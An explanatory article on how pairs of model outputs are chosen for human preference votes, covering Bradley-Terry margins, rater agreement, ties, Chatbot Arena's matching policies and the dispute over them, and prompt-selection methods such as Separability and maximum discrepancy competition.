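# Choosing which pairs of model outputs to show human raters

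## What a vote between two outputs measures

Pairwise human evaluation measures language models by having a person, called a rater, read a pair of outputs for the same prompt side by side and vote for the better one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, where visitors type any prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users in the site's first nine months. Even at that scale, raters see a tiny fraction of the pairs that the models could produce, and the choice of which pairs to show, whether made by a person or by software, affects the results.

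### One comparison from start to finish

On Arena, the user writes a prompt, reads two models' outputs and clicks a button for the better one. A user who can't decide may keep chatting until one model seems better, or click "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

Controlled studies fix more of this in advance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared the outputs of six models on MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared two-turn questions. Raters judged which assistant better followed the user's instructions and answered the question. They were told to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail in a single vote, to ignore the outputs' length and order, and to use the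 tie button sparingly.

Studies differ in which answers they let raters give. A forced choice allows only "left" or "right". Many studies add a tie. Others ask raters how strongly they prefer one output. NVIDIA, for example, offers five options from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with separate buttons for calling both outputs bad and for skipping.

Chiang and colleagues asked raters to compare outputs rather than score each one because a consistent scoring standard is hard to set across many people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. The same 15 experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways, and their rankings matched each other better when they came from comparisons (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings). However, comparisons give only an order and no absolute level of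 quality, so a model can win every vote and still be bad.

### What people do with the votes

The obvious use is ranking models, as Arena does.

A second use is checking an automatic judge, a language model or metric that votes on pairs in place of a person. Researchers run the judge on pairs that raters have already voted on and count how often its votes match theirs. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with the expert raters on 85% of the pairs where neither called a tie, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%.

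Votes are also used to train a reward model, which learns to predict which output people prefer and then guides the training of a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical example. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One output answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second output, so the reward model learns to score it higher.

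### Where a pair comes from

Making a pair requires choosing two models, a prompt to give them, and one sampled output from each. The prompt can matter as much as the choice of models, which gets most of the attention. Chiang and colleagues matched GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from 2023, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the automatic judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations.

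A model can give a different answer each time it runs. To test judges on hard cases, the MT-bench researchers ran GPT-3.5 twice on the same question and got pairs so similar that people sometimes could not tell them apart. A strong model and a weak one can also produce nearly equal outputs if the prompt is easy or the weak model happens to produce an unusually good answer. Raters see only the outputs, so their votes compare those two outputs, which may differ by more or less than the models do in general.

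### The margin and the Bradley-Terry formula

Call the quality difference between the two outputs of a pair its margin, d. A pair with a small margin is a close pair and one with a large margin is a far pair. The standard way to turn a margin into a prediction about votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability p that a rater votes for the better output:

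p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

At d = 0, the two outputs are equally likely to win. As d grows, p approaches 1 but never reaches it. The odds that the better output wins are e^d to 1, which is about 2.7 to 1 at d = 1 and about 20 to 1 at d = 3.

Analysts can't observe d directly, so they use the formula to find the quality scores that make the recorded votes most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, votes can determine only the differences between scores, since adding ten points to every output's score leaves every prediction unchanged. Arena fits one score per model, averaging over the prompts its users typed, whereas a reward model scores each output given its prompt. Here, d is the margin between the two outputs shown to the rater.

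### How often two raters agree

Suppose two raters vote independently on the same pair and neither may call a tie. Both pick the better output with probability p × p. Both pick the worse one with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). These are the only ways to agree, so the chance of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

| Margin d | Chance that the better output wins a vote, p | Chance that two raters agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
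| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The same raters produce every row of the table, with the same care and the same idea of quality, so the differences in agreement come only from the pairs. Two studies could use the same raters and report 91% agreement in one and 53% in the other. Dropping the close pairs from a study will raise its reported agreement even though the raters haven't changed.

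Real votes show this slope. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, agreement between GPT-4 and human raters rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rate between the two models grew. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, two experts voting on Arena pairs agreed on 89.8% of pairs when GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13b-chat, but on 79.4% when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. This result fits the slope imperfectly, because one of the experts gave GPT-4-Turbo a slightly higher win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo than against Llama-2-13b-chat. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to prompts with no single right answer.

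A disagreement therefore means different things at different margins. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) notes that reversing a vote changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly the margin. At a margin of d = 0.5, a rater should vote for the worse output 38% of the time, so one such vote is almost no evidence about the rater. At d = 3 this should happen 5% of the time, and a rater who does it often either rates poorly or has different tastes.

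Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. The chance term depends on how often each rater gives each answer, so two raters who each vote "left" half the time would be expected to agree on half the pairs by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

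Kappa still depends on the margin. If the better output appears on the left half the time, kappa is (2p − 1)², which is 0, 0.06, 0.21, 0.58 and 0.82 for the five rows of the table. Kappa also depends on how the analyst records the votes. Suppose model A is better by d = 3 in every pair. If the analyst records the votes as "left" and "right", with sides assigned at random, kappa is 0.82. If the analyst records the same votes as "A" and "B", kappa is zero, because two raters who each choose A 95% of the time would agree 91% of the time by chance.

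Still, correcting for chance is useful because raw percentages overstate how well raters agree. *WorldJen* (2026), which presents a benchmark for video models, reports that raters agreed on 66.9% of 750 shared pairs, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two raters, was only 0.273. The size of the correction also depends on how chance agreement is calculated. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three raters four permitted answers and found that all three agreed on 39.18% of samples, compared with 6.25% expected if they had guessed uniformly. But raters seldom use four answers equally often. *DiPietro-Hazari Kappa* (2022) calculates chance agreement from the squared share of each answer. Taking answer shares into account can raise the baseline considerably. If the raters had used only two of the four answers, equally often, three raters guessing at random would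 all agree 25% of the time.

### What the formula assumes

The table assumes a single quality scale, raters who share it, and no ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions for the Bradley-Terry model: orderings are consistent, quality is a single number, votes depend only on the difference in quality, and it doesn't matter who the rater is. It warns that these assumptions often don't hold in practice.

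If outputs can be ranked on a single scale, then whenever X tends to beat Y and Y tends to beat Z, X must also tend to beat Z. This can fail when outputs have different strengths. Raters may prefer X to Y because it is more accurate, Y to Z because it is better organised, and Z to X because it is much friendlier, and giving each output a single score cannot reproduce all three preferences.

Raters also differ in how noisy they are. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes variants of the model that multiply the margin by a reliability figure for each rater. A rater with reliability 2 votes on a pair with d = 1 the way the standard rater votes on a pair with d = 2. A rater with reliability 0 votes at random on every pair, and so agrees with any other rater half the time.

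Differences in taste are harder to handle than differences in noise, because pooling votes across raters can hide them completely. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two populations of users choosing among six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, each of ten equal groups has its own ranking. Every head-to-head contest has the same result in both populations, so Bradley-Terry returns the same ranking for both.

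When a contest splits 60 to 40, two randomly chosen raters will agree 52% of the time, whether each is unsure or each is certain and they belong to opposing camps. The formula still gives the right number in the second case, but d then measures how lopsided the split in taste is, not a difference in quality. Showing the same pair to the same rater twice would distinguish the two cases.

### What happens when raters may call a tie

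Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties make up roughly 30–40% of votes in three public arena datasets.

Their effect on an agreement rate is large, and depends mostly on bookkeeping. Take two raters and pairs with d = 1, and let each rater independently call a tie 35% of the time. If "tie" is simply a third answer that has to match, the raters agree on 38% of pairs. If the analyst discards every pair on which either rater called a tie, agreement is 61%, as in the table. If a tie counts as agreeing with anything, it is 83%. (Real raters probably call more ties on close pairs, in which case discarding ties also discards close pairs and pushes the middle figure up further.)

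Published agreement rates change just as much depending on how ties are treated. On the first turn of MT-bench, human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties left out, compared with 33% and 50% for guessing. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) compared the votes of two automatic judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In one set of comparisons, their agreement rose from 30.5% to 86.5% when a tie counted as agreeing with either verdict. Agreement rates from two studies can't be meaningfully compared without knowing how each study treated ties.

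A judge and a group of raters may also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn prompts. If raters call a tie on a third of pairs, a judge that does so on only 4.25% can agree with them on at most about 71% of pairs, however well it judges quality.

Rating systems treat a tie as a sign that the two models are equally good, so they pull the two scores together. Tang and colleagues found little support for this. Ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings than between models further apart. They were about 1.37 times as likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 graded as easiest, and 1.35 times as likely on those it graded as most objective, among the 3,000 it graded. This makes sense because raters compare outputs rather than models, and even two very unequal models will give about equally good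 answers when asked for the capital of France.

The basic formula does not model ties, but extensions of it do. Zhao and colleagues, for example, fitted one developed by Davidson.

### Win rates and the target population

A win rate is the share of votes that one model wins against another, with a tie counted as half a win. Fifty wins, thirty ties and twenty losses give a win rate of 65%.

A win rate is always measured over some set of pairs. A study's target population is the full set of prompts, models and outputs that researchers want to draw conclusions about, and the pairs that raters saw may not resemble it. The mix of prompts can change the win rate substantially. GPT-4's win rate against Llama-2-70b-chat is 75% when there are equal numbers of game-programming and film prompts, 92% when nine in ten prompts are about game programming, and 58% when nine in ten are about films. Each figure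 is correct for its own mix, and the models and judge are the same in all three cases.

Two studies can report the same win rate even if their raters agree at different rates. If half the pairs have d = 0 and half have d = 3, the better model wins 73% of votes and two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If every pair has d just under 1, the better model still wins 73% of votes, but two raters agree on only 60% of pairs.

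Chiang and colleagues define a model's score relative to a stated distribution over pairs of models. By default, every pair counts equally in that distribution, and they weight the votes to match it because the site shows some pairs more often than others. This weighting does not correct for the mix of prompts, which depends on who visits the site. Chiang and colleagues expected the visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts might not resemble those used in production or in specialised fields. More votes from the same visitors would make the win rates more precise, but the win rates would still describe only performance on those visitors' prompts.

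## Choosing which models to match

With 28 models, there are 378 possible pairs of models to compare. The simplest rule is uniform matching, which gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. Its results are easy to interpret because a model's raw win rate is then its average result against all the other models. But uniform matching uses many votes on pairs with a predictable winner. Other rules give more votes to similar models, new models or the leaders, or run a kind of tournament in which the results so far determine the next pairs.

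### Why close matches are attractive

Software picks the two models before either answers, so a matching rule can't use the margin between their outputs. Instead, it uses d, the gap between the models' Bradley-Terry scores, which is an average over prompts.

One vote gives p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about d. Fisher information here is the square of the rate at which p changes with d, divided by the variance, or noise, of a single vote. If d rises slightly, p rises by p(1 − p) times as much, so p changes fastest when it is near one half. The variance is also p(1 − p), so dividing the squared rate by it leaves p(1 − p).

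This is 0.25 at d = 0 and 0.045 at d = 3, so a vote on the lopsided matchup gives less than a fifth as much information. The better model wins 95% of votes at d = 3 and 97% at d = 3.5, and it takes many votes to tell those rates apart.

| Gap d | Information per vote, p(1 − p) | Votes needed to estimate d to within 0.4 | Votes needed to estimate the win rate to within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
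| 0 | 0.250 | 96 | 384 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 122 | 302 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 229 | 161 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 531 | 69 |

The vote counts are for 95% confidence intervals. A lopsided matchup needs more votes to measure d but fewer to measure the win rate, because nearly all the votes go the same way.

Ranking models only requires getting their order right, so for most matchups neither figure has to be precise. The order is in doubt only when a matchup is close. It takes about 20 votes for a gap of 1 to be two standard errors from zero, and about 400 for a gap of 0.2.

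Matching each model only with its near equals pushes every raw win rate towards 50%, so the study has to report fitted scores instead. The same raters will also agree with each other less often than they would under uniform matching.

### Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule

Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that considers both how uncertain a matchup's result is and how many votes it already has. Suppose a matchup has n votes and its results have an estimated spread of s. The width of its confidence interval is proportional to s/√n, and one more vote would reduce that to s/√(n + 1). The rule picks each matchup with a probability proportional to the reduction:

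s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

For a given s, a matchup with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. How evenly matched the models are matters less. If s is √(p(1 − p)), the spread of a single vote, an even matchup is only about 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as one at d = 3 with the same number of votes. New models' matchups have few votes, so the rule chooses them often without any special treatment.

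To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 past votes and used those scores to simulate new votes, with matchups chosen either by the rule or at random. Estimating the win matrix (the table of every model's win rate against every other) to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random matching. Estimating the models' scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random matching.

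The rule saved 35% of the votes on the win matrix but only 5% on the scores, probably because it targets the win rates of individual matchups, whereas a model's score pools its votes against all opponents, so one poorly measured matchup affects it little. The 5% figure is more relevant to leaderboards, which rank models by score. The artificial votes also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, unlike votes from real raters.

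### Arena's current policy and the dispute over unequal matching

Arena's published policy no longer follows the 2024 formula. In September 2025 the site, then called LMArena, gave public models more matches the higher their scores and the wider their confidence intervals (LMArena, 2025). Under the policy last updated on 30 April 2026, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments such as extra matches for new or leading models, but the policy doesn't specify the size of these adjustments (Arena, 2026). Every match includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of matches are between two public models, so up to 80% can involve a model still in private testing. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, to join the leaderboard.

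Arena says that unequal matching leaves its scores unbiased because it reweights the votes when it computes them. But according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, reweighting widens the confidence intervals, so more models end up tied.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the site's matching favoured large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, and the team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models on the leaderboard seemed to appear unusually rarely. They scraped 5,800 matches between January and March 2025 and calculated what share of each day's matches each model took part in. The highest daily share was 34% for models from Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. With 100 models and uniform matching, each would take part in 2% of matches.

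These are single-day peaks from a sample that averages about 65 matches a day, so chance will have raised some of them, and the typical rates were probably closer together. But chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap between 2% and 34%.

Extra matches also give a company more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixture from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that resembles Arena's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Reweighting the votes afterwards does not reduce this advantage.

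Some models got almost no matches at all. Singh and colleagues counted 205 public models, out of 243, that the site had quietly stopped showing, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries. Retirement matters for the models that remain, because their scores depend partly on whom they have played. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, took 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and deleted every match of the most influential model. This removed 6.2% of the votes, and 28 models changed rank, by as many as 10 places. (Arena keeps a retired model's old votes, so retirement should have a milder effect than deletion.)

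LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the paper's figures, including an 8.8% share for open models, which LMArena put at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about what counts as open. In the published paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, received another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. The Decoder reported that LMArena was reviewing the recommendation to choose models more fairly. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to return to the 2024 rule, but the site has since moved towards uniform matching.

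### Matching neighbours

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) restricted matches to models of similar strength. The platform collects votes inside consumer apps, mostly from an app for chatting with fictional characters. It first finds a rough position for each new model through placement matches. The newcomer plays a set number of matches against the model in the middle of the ranking, then against the middle of the upper half if it wins the round or the lower half if it loses, and so on. With about 50 ranked models, this takes around five rounds. Short rounds can give the wrong result, since a newcomer that should win 60% of votes will lose most of the votes in a ten-vote round about one time in six.

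After placement, the new model is matched only with models whose scores lie within a fixed distance of its own, with priority for those it has rarely been matched with. Wang and colleagues call this proximity sampling. They simulated 100 models spread over 1,000 points on the Elo scale, a rating scale from chess on which a 150-point lead means winning about 70% of the time. Limiting most matches to models within about 150 points of each other recovered the true scores best. They also calculated that, compared with random matching, proximity sampling cuts the total variance of the estimated scores by 37% with 10,000 votes and by 32% with a million.

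Making the limit too narrow hurts accuracy. If models meet only their nearest neighbours, an analyst has to compare distant models by adding up many small gaps, and the errors add up too. Direct matches remain worthwhile even between models that are quite far apart. With a fixed number of votes for two models at d = 3, splitting the votes between two steps of 1.5, through a model halfway between them, gives an estimate with a variance about 20% higher than direct matches would. At d = 4 the two-step route is better, with a variance about a third lower.

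Proximity sampling gained less on real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, comparing proximity sampling with the matchups Arena had used. To bring the typical error in the scores down to about 3 points, proximity sampling needed 66% of the votes, about an eighth fewer than the 75% needed with Arena's sequence. With limits tighter than about 250 points, proximity sampling generally did worse than Arena's sequence, because many models had too few neighbours to be paired with. The replay measured error against the scores from the full set of votes, which have errors of their own, so it shows how quickly scores from some of the votes approach the scores from all of them.

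*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study of 23,404 people in the US and UK. The participants covered 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country, and the study ran a separate tournament of 28 models for each group. Each tournament used TrueSkill, a rating system that tracks a model's estimated skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, to pick the matchups with the least predictable results.

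Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Uniform matching would have given each of the 378 matchups only five to seven votes per group, so the choice of matchups matters more when a study splits its raters into groups. Separate tournaments also prevent one group's preferences from affecting which models another group sees. The study found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Its main results don't measure how many votes the matching saved.

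### Moving votes away from weak models

A study that only has to find the best model doesn't need to measure the worst ones precisely. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 290,000 human scores from 37 campaigns at WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. The campaigns averaged 15 models and 570 items each.

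The simplest method from Zouhar and colleagues first gives every model five evaluations, then picks models with probability inversely proportional to their current rank. With 15 models, the leader gets about 30% of the remaining evaluations and the last model gets 2%, whereas equal allocation would give each model 6.7%. They judged the results by a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top places. It averaged 0.924 with equal allocation and 0.951 with allocation by rank. A method that permanently drops the weakest models in stages reached 0.949, so eliminating models was no better than evaluating them less often.

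They also proved that if every model's scores are equally noisy, the best share of evaluations for a model is proportional to the square root of its weight, which represents how much its position matters. Weights of one over the rank squared therefore give the one-over-rank rule. Equal weights give equal shares, so this kind of allocation has no benefit when every rank matters equally.

The raters in these campaigns scored one translation at a time, so the size of the gain may be different for votes on pairs. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that raters may become stricter as the outputs they see improve during the study. This should affect votes on pairs less, since a stricter rater applies the same standard to both outputs. WMT adopted dynamic allocation for its 2026 competition.

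Uniform matching can work well, at least in tests without human raters. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares ranking methods on synthetic data and on results from Atari-playing programs. Its error measure combines how often a method puts the wrong models in the top group and how badly it orders that group. Elo ratings from uniformly random matchups consistently reduced this error, although a newer method did better on the Atari data.

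### Which rule fits which question

To find the best model, a study can first collect the same small number of votes on every model and then concentrate on matches among the leaders. It should still show the others occasionally, because a good model can lose its early matches by chance.

Uniform matching is a sensible default for ranking all the models when they are similar in strength. If no two models are more than d = 1 apart, even the most lopsided matchup yields 79% as much information per vote as an even one, so choosing matchups more carefully would save few votes. Uniform matching also avoids the inflated reliability figures that can result when earlier votes determine later matchups. When the models range from very weak to very strong, it is worth setting a generous limit on the gap in strength between paired models. So far, the savings in votes needed to estimate scores range from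 5% in Chiang and colleagues' test to about an eighth in the Chatbot Arena replay and roughly a third in simulations, so a designer shouldn't expect to halve the number of votes.

Unequal matching is well suited to adding a new model to an existing ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues added 12 matches to each of seven datasets, five of AI model comparisons and two of sports results, to narrow the confidence interval of one chosen competitor. Matches selected for this purpose narrowed it by 0.17% to 0.72% on average, depending on the dataset, while random matches narrowed it by at most 0.08%. Most random matches don't involve the chosen competitor. Arena-style sampling came close to the best method on several datasets when it was limited to matches involving that competitor.

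To estimate a single win rate, such as that of a new version of a model against the old one, researchers should use every vote on that matchup. Votes on matchups with other models can help only through the Bradley-Terry formula, which fails when raters' preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A). The number of votes needed depends on the expected result. A precision of 5 percentage points takes about 384 votes if the two versions are equal and 302 if the new one is better by d = 1. To estimate how often a model beats a field of opponents, researchers should match it against them in the proportions that define the field, whether or not those matches are close.

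## Choosing prompts and outputs that raters can tell apart

After choosing two models to compare, researchers still have to choose which prompts to give them and which outputs to show raters. Two models often write nearly the same thing. In one example from *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024), two models simplified a sentence about the drug stiripentol. One wrote that it "is absorbed quickly" and the other that it "is rapidly absorbed", and both said its concentration peaks at about 1.5 hours. A rater who has to pick the better output is more or less guessing.

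The vote also depends on which samples the study draws. A rater might prefer model A's first summary of an article to model B's, then prefer B's second summary to A's. Ghosh and colleagues measured this on 100 news articles. Raters saw five pairs of summaries per article, each newly sampled from the same two models, and picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time.

Five out of five is a strict standard, though. A rater who guesses at random would meet it 6% of the time, and one with an independent 86% chance of favouring the same model on each pair would meet it 46% of the time.

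### Different wording and different quality

Most methods for finding better prompts measure how different two outputs are as texts, since this requires no votes. But what makes a pair easy to judge is its margin, the difference in quality. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, give two examples from a task in which a model has to build a sentence from a few given words:

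- For "kitchen, sit, table", one output is "A man sits at a table in a kitchen" and the other is "The kitchen sits at the table". The sentences share most of their words, but the second is nonsense.
- For "jump, pool, swimsuit", one output describes a girl jumping into a pool and the other warns against jumping in without a swimsuit. The sentences are very different and about equally good.

Identical outputs have a margin of zero, and nearly identical ones usually have a small margin, though a wrong digit or a missing "not" can make it large. Very different outputs can have any margin. Textual difference is therefore more useful for ruling out pairs that probably aren't worth a vote than for choosing good ones.

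### How Separability works

Ghosh and colleagues designed a measure called Separability, which estimates how easily a reader could tell two models' outputs apart on a given prompt. It takes several samples from each model, five by default, and calculates three averages:

- how similar model A's outputs are to one another
- how similar model B's outputs are to one another
- how similar A's outputs are to B's, over all 25 combinations

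Separability, δ, is the larger of the two self-similarities minus the cross-similarity:

δ = max(self-similarity of A, self-similarity of B) − cross-similarity

If A's outputs have a self-similarity of 0.8, B's have 0.6 and the cross-similarity is 0.5, then δ = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The table compares this prompt with three other invented ones.

| Outputs | Self-similarity of A | Self-similarity of B | Cross-similarity | δ |
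| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each model repeats itself, but the two differ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A is more predictable than B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Both models vary a lot | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| All the outputs are alike | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The last two prompts score low for opposite reasons. When both models' outputs vary a lot, any single pair may look very different, but that difference is weak evidence of how the models differ in general. Comparing only one output from each model would not show this. The formula uses the larger of the two self-similarities because one predictable model is enough to make the two distinguishable.

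The user chooses how to measure similarity. For most tasks, Ghosh and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning using a language model's internal representations, and added a penalty for differences in length. For translation they used BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, because small differences in wording matter more there. They rescaled the similarities to a range of 0 to 1.

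Separability varied with both the models and the task. GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL, an older Google model, were much easier to tell apart than Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models with similar training. Most model pairs scored low on summarising news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and higher on summarising chat conversations (SAMSum). Scores on sentence simplification varied widely, partly because the instructions didn't specify a length and the models wrote very different amounts. A high score can therefore reflect a difference in length alone.

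### The human study of Separability

To test whether Separability predicts consistent votes, Ghosh and colleagues hired 30 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, a rater read an article or conversation and voted on five pairs of summaries, with a no-preference option. The study covered four settings. Average Separability was low (about 0.2) for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna-7B on CNN/DailyMail, high (about 0.7) for GPT-3.5 against FLAN-T5-XXL on the same dataset, and in between for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-7B against Mistral-7B on SAMSum. Each setting had 50 texts, and three raters voted on each text, which produced 600 sets of five votes.

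A rating set scored zero for consistency if the rater voted for each model at least once. Otherwise, its score was the share of votes that were not ties, so four votes for A and one tie scored 0.8.

Consistency rose with Separability in all four settings. At a Separability of 0.2 or below, most rating sets were inconsistent. At around 0.4, inconsistent sets were a minority in every setting. Three automatic judges that repeated the tasks were also more consistent at higher Separability.

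Raters voted more consistently on GPT-3.5 against FLAN-T5-XXL than in the other settings, even where Separability was low, probably because the two models differed more in quality. Votes on SAMSum were less consistent at every level of Separability. So a Separability score of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing for every pair of models, and a designer who wants to use a cutoff should run a small pilot first.

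It's also unclear from the study whether a rater who switches from A to B is responding to real differences between the samples or is unsure. Showing raters the same pair twice would have helped to distinguish these two causes of inconsistency, but the study didn't do this.

Ghosh and colleagues warn against filtering out prompts with low Separability, because this can bias the results and those prompts can still be informative. They suggest sampling high-scoring prompts more often, or sampling from every range of Separability. For example, a study with 200 votes could take 50 prompts from each of four ranges, as long as the analyst later weights each range by its true share of the prompts.

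Separability can also be used to weight votes in Elo ratings. In one pilot, a vote on a prompt with δ = 0.7 moved the ratings about six times as far as one on a prompt with δ = 0.1. The weighting narrowed the gaps between the models, but the pilot used very few votes. Weighting also changes what a rating measures, since prompts on which the models behave alike hardly count.

### Which samples to show

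Separability is measured for each prompt, not each pair of outputs, so it doesn't determine which of the sampled outputs a rater should see. The safest choice is to draw one output at random from each model, using the settings real users would get. Picking each model's best sample, or the two samples that differ most, wouldn't compare the models as users typically experience them.

A study can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model nearly always gives the same output to the same prompt. Boubdir and colleagues ran their Flan-T5 models this way. The votes then apply only to that setting, which may not be the one people use.

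For estimating a win rate, new prompts usually help more than extra samples on old ones. Suppose model A wins 80% of votes on half of all prompts and 20% on the other half, and a study collects 500 votes. With 500 prompts and one pair each, the standard error of the win rate is 2.2 percentage points. With 100 prompts and five pairs each, it is 3.5 points, because the study covers fewer prompts. Repeated sampling makes sense when prompts are scarce or when the study is meant to measure how much a result depends on which outputs were sampled.

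### Putting likely ties last

Boubdir and colleagues ranked prompts so that raters would reach the likely ties last. They used KL divergence and cross-entropy, two standard measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Each model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its own output, and the measures compare the two lists position by position. Because the measures compare the models' confidence and ignore the content of the outputs, two outputs that contradict each other can score as similar if the models had similar confidence in them.

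The ranking worked best for comparing two sizes of Flan-T5. The top 20% of prompts by KL divergence produced 55% fewer ties than randomly chosen prompts. For two sizes of Dolly, another model family, the reduction was 22%. For comparisons between Flan-T5 and Dolly, ranking by cross-entropy reduced ties by about 10%, while ranking by KL divergence increased them by 1.4%. Boubdir and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to models from different families tying less often anyway. The method also requires token probabilities, which companies don't always provide for their models.

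Fewer ties don't necessarily make a comparison more accurate. Over all the prompts, the two Dolly models finished less than 6 Elo points apart, which corresponds to the better one winning about 51% of votes. With ranked prompts, one model led steadily from early on, whereas with randomly ordered prompts the lead kept changing. But the most useful thing to know about these models is that they are about equally good, and the ties are part of the evidence for that. Boubdir and colleagues caution that their ranking may under-represent prompts on which models give consistent outputs, and they recommend using it to decide which prompts to show first, not which to exclude.

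### Picking the largest differences

A more aggressive approach is to search a large pool for the prompts on which two models' outputs differ most. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, gave eight models 30,000 prompts in each of four areas: scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding. For each pair of models, they repeatedly picked the prompt with the lowest value of

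similarity of the two outputs + λ × similarity to the prompts already picked

where λ sets how much variety matters. Without the second term, four of the ten writing prompts were about poetry. Thirteen postgraduates then voted on ten prompts per pair of models, or 280 pairs of outputs in each area.

In mathematics, the selected prompts ranked seven models in almost the same order as GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. They swapped only the bottom two, which had solved 11.3% and 13.5% of the problems. Ten random prompts per pair of models put the second-best model fifth, although another random draw might have done better. The selected prompts spread the models over 355 Elo points and the random ones over 81, so the distances between models can't be assumed to hold for mathematics prompts in general.

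Mathematics suits this method because if two final answers differ, at most one is right. Writing suits it less well because most of the selected prompts were open-ended requests, such as short stories or holiday recipes, where two outputs can have nothing in common and both be good. Raters tended to prefer the longer, more detailed output. GPT-4-Turbo, ranked first, averaged 455 words, while ChatGLM3-6B, ranked last, averaged 221. Selecting for difference had shifted the prompts towards free-form tasks, where a preference for length can affect the vote more.

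Feng and colleagues recognise that very different outputs can still tie, because both are good or because both fail in different ways. Neither kind of tie helps much in ranking the models, though cases where both fail are useful to developers. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) builds on the same idea to compare reward models.

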